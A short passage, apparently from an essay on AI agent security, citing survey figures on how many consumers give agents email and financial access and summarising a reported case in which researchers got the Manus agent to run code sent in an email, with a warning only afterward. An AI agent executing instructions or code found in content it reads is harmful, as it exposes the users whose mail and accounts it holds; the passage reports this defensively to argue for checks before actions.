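Many people give agents much wider access. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 report by the company Menlo, in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. It also describes how researchers at Salt Labs got Manus, an agent connected to Gmail, to run code from an email. They received a warning from Manus only after the code had run, a flaw that has since been fixed. A warning after the action can help with the clean-up, but only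 a check or limit applied beforehand can prevent the action.
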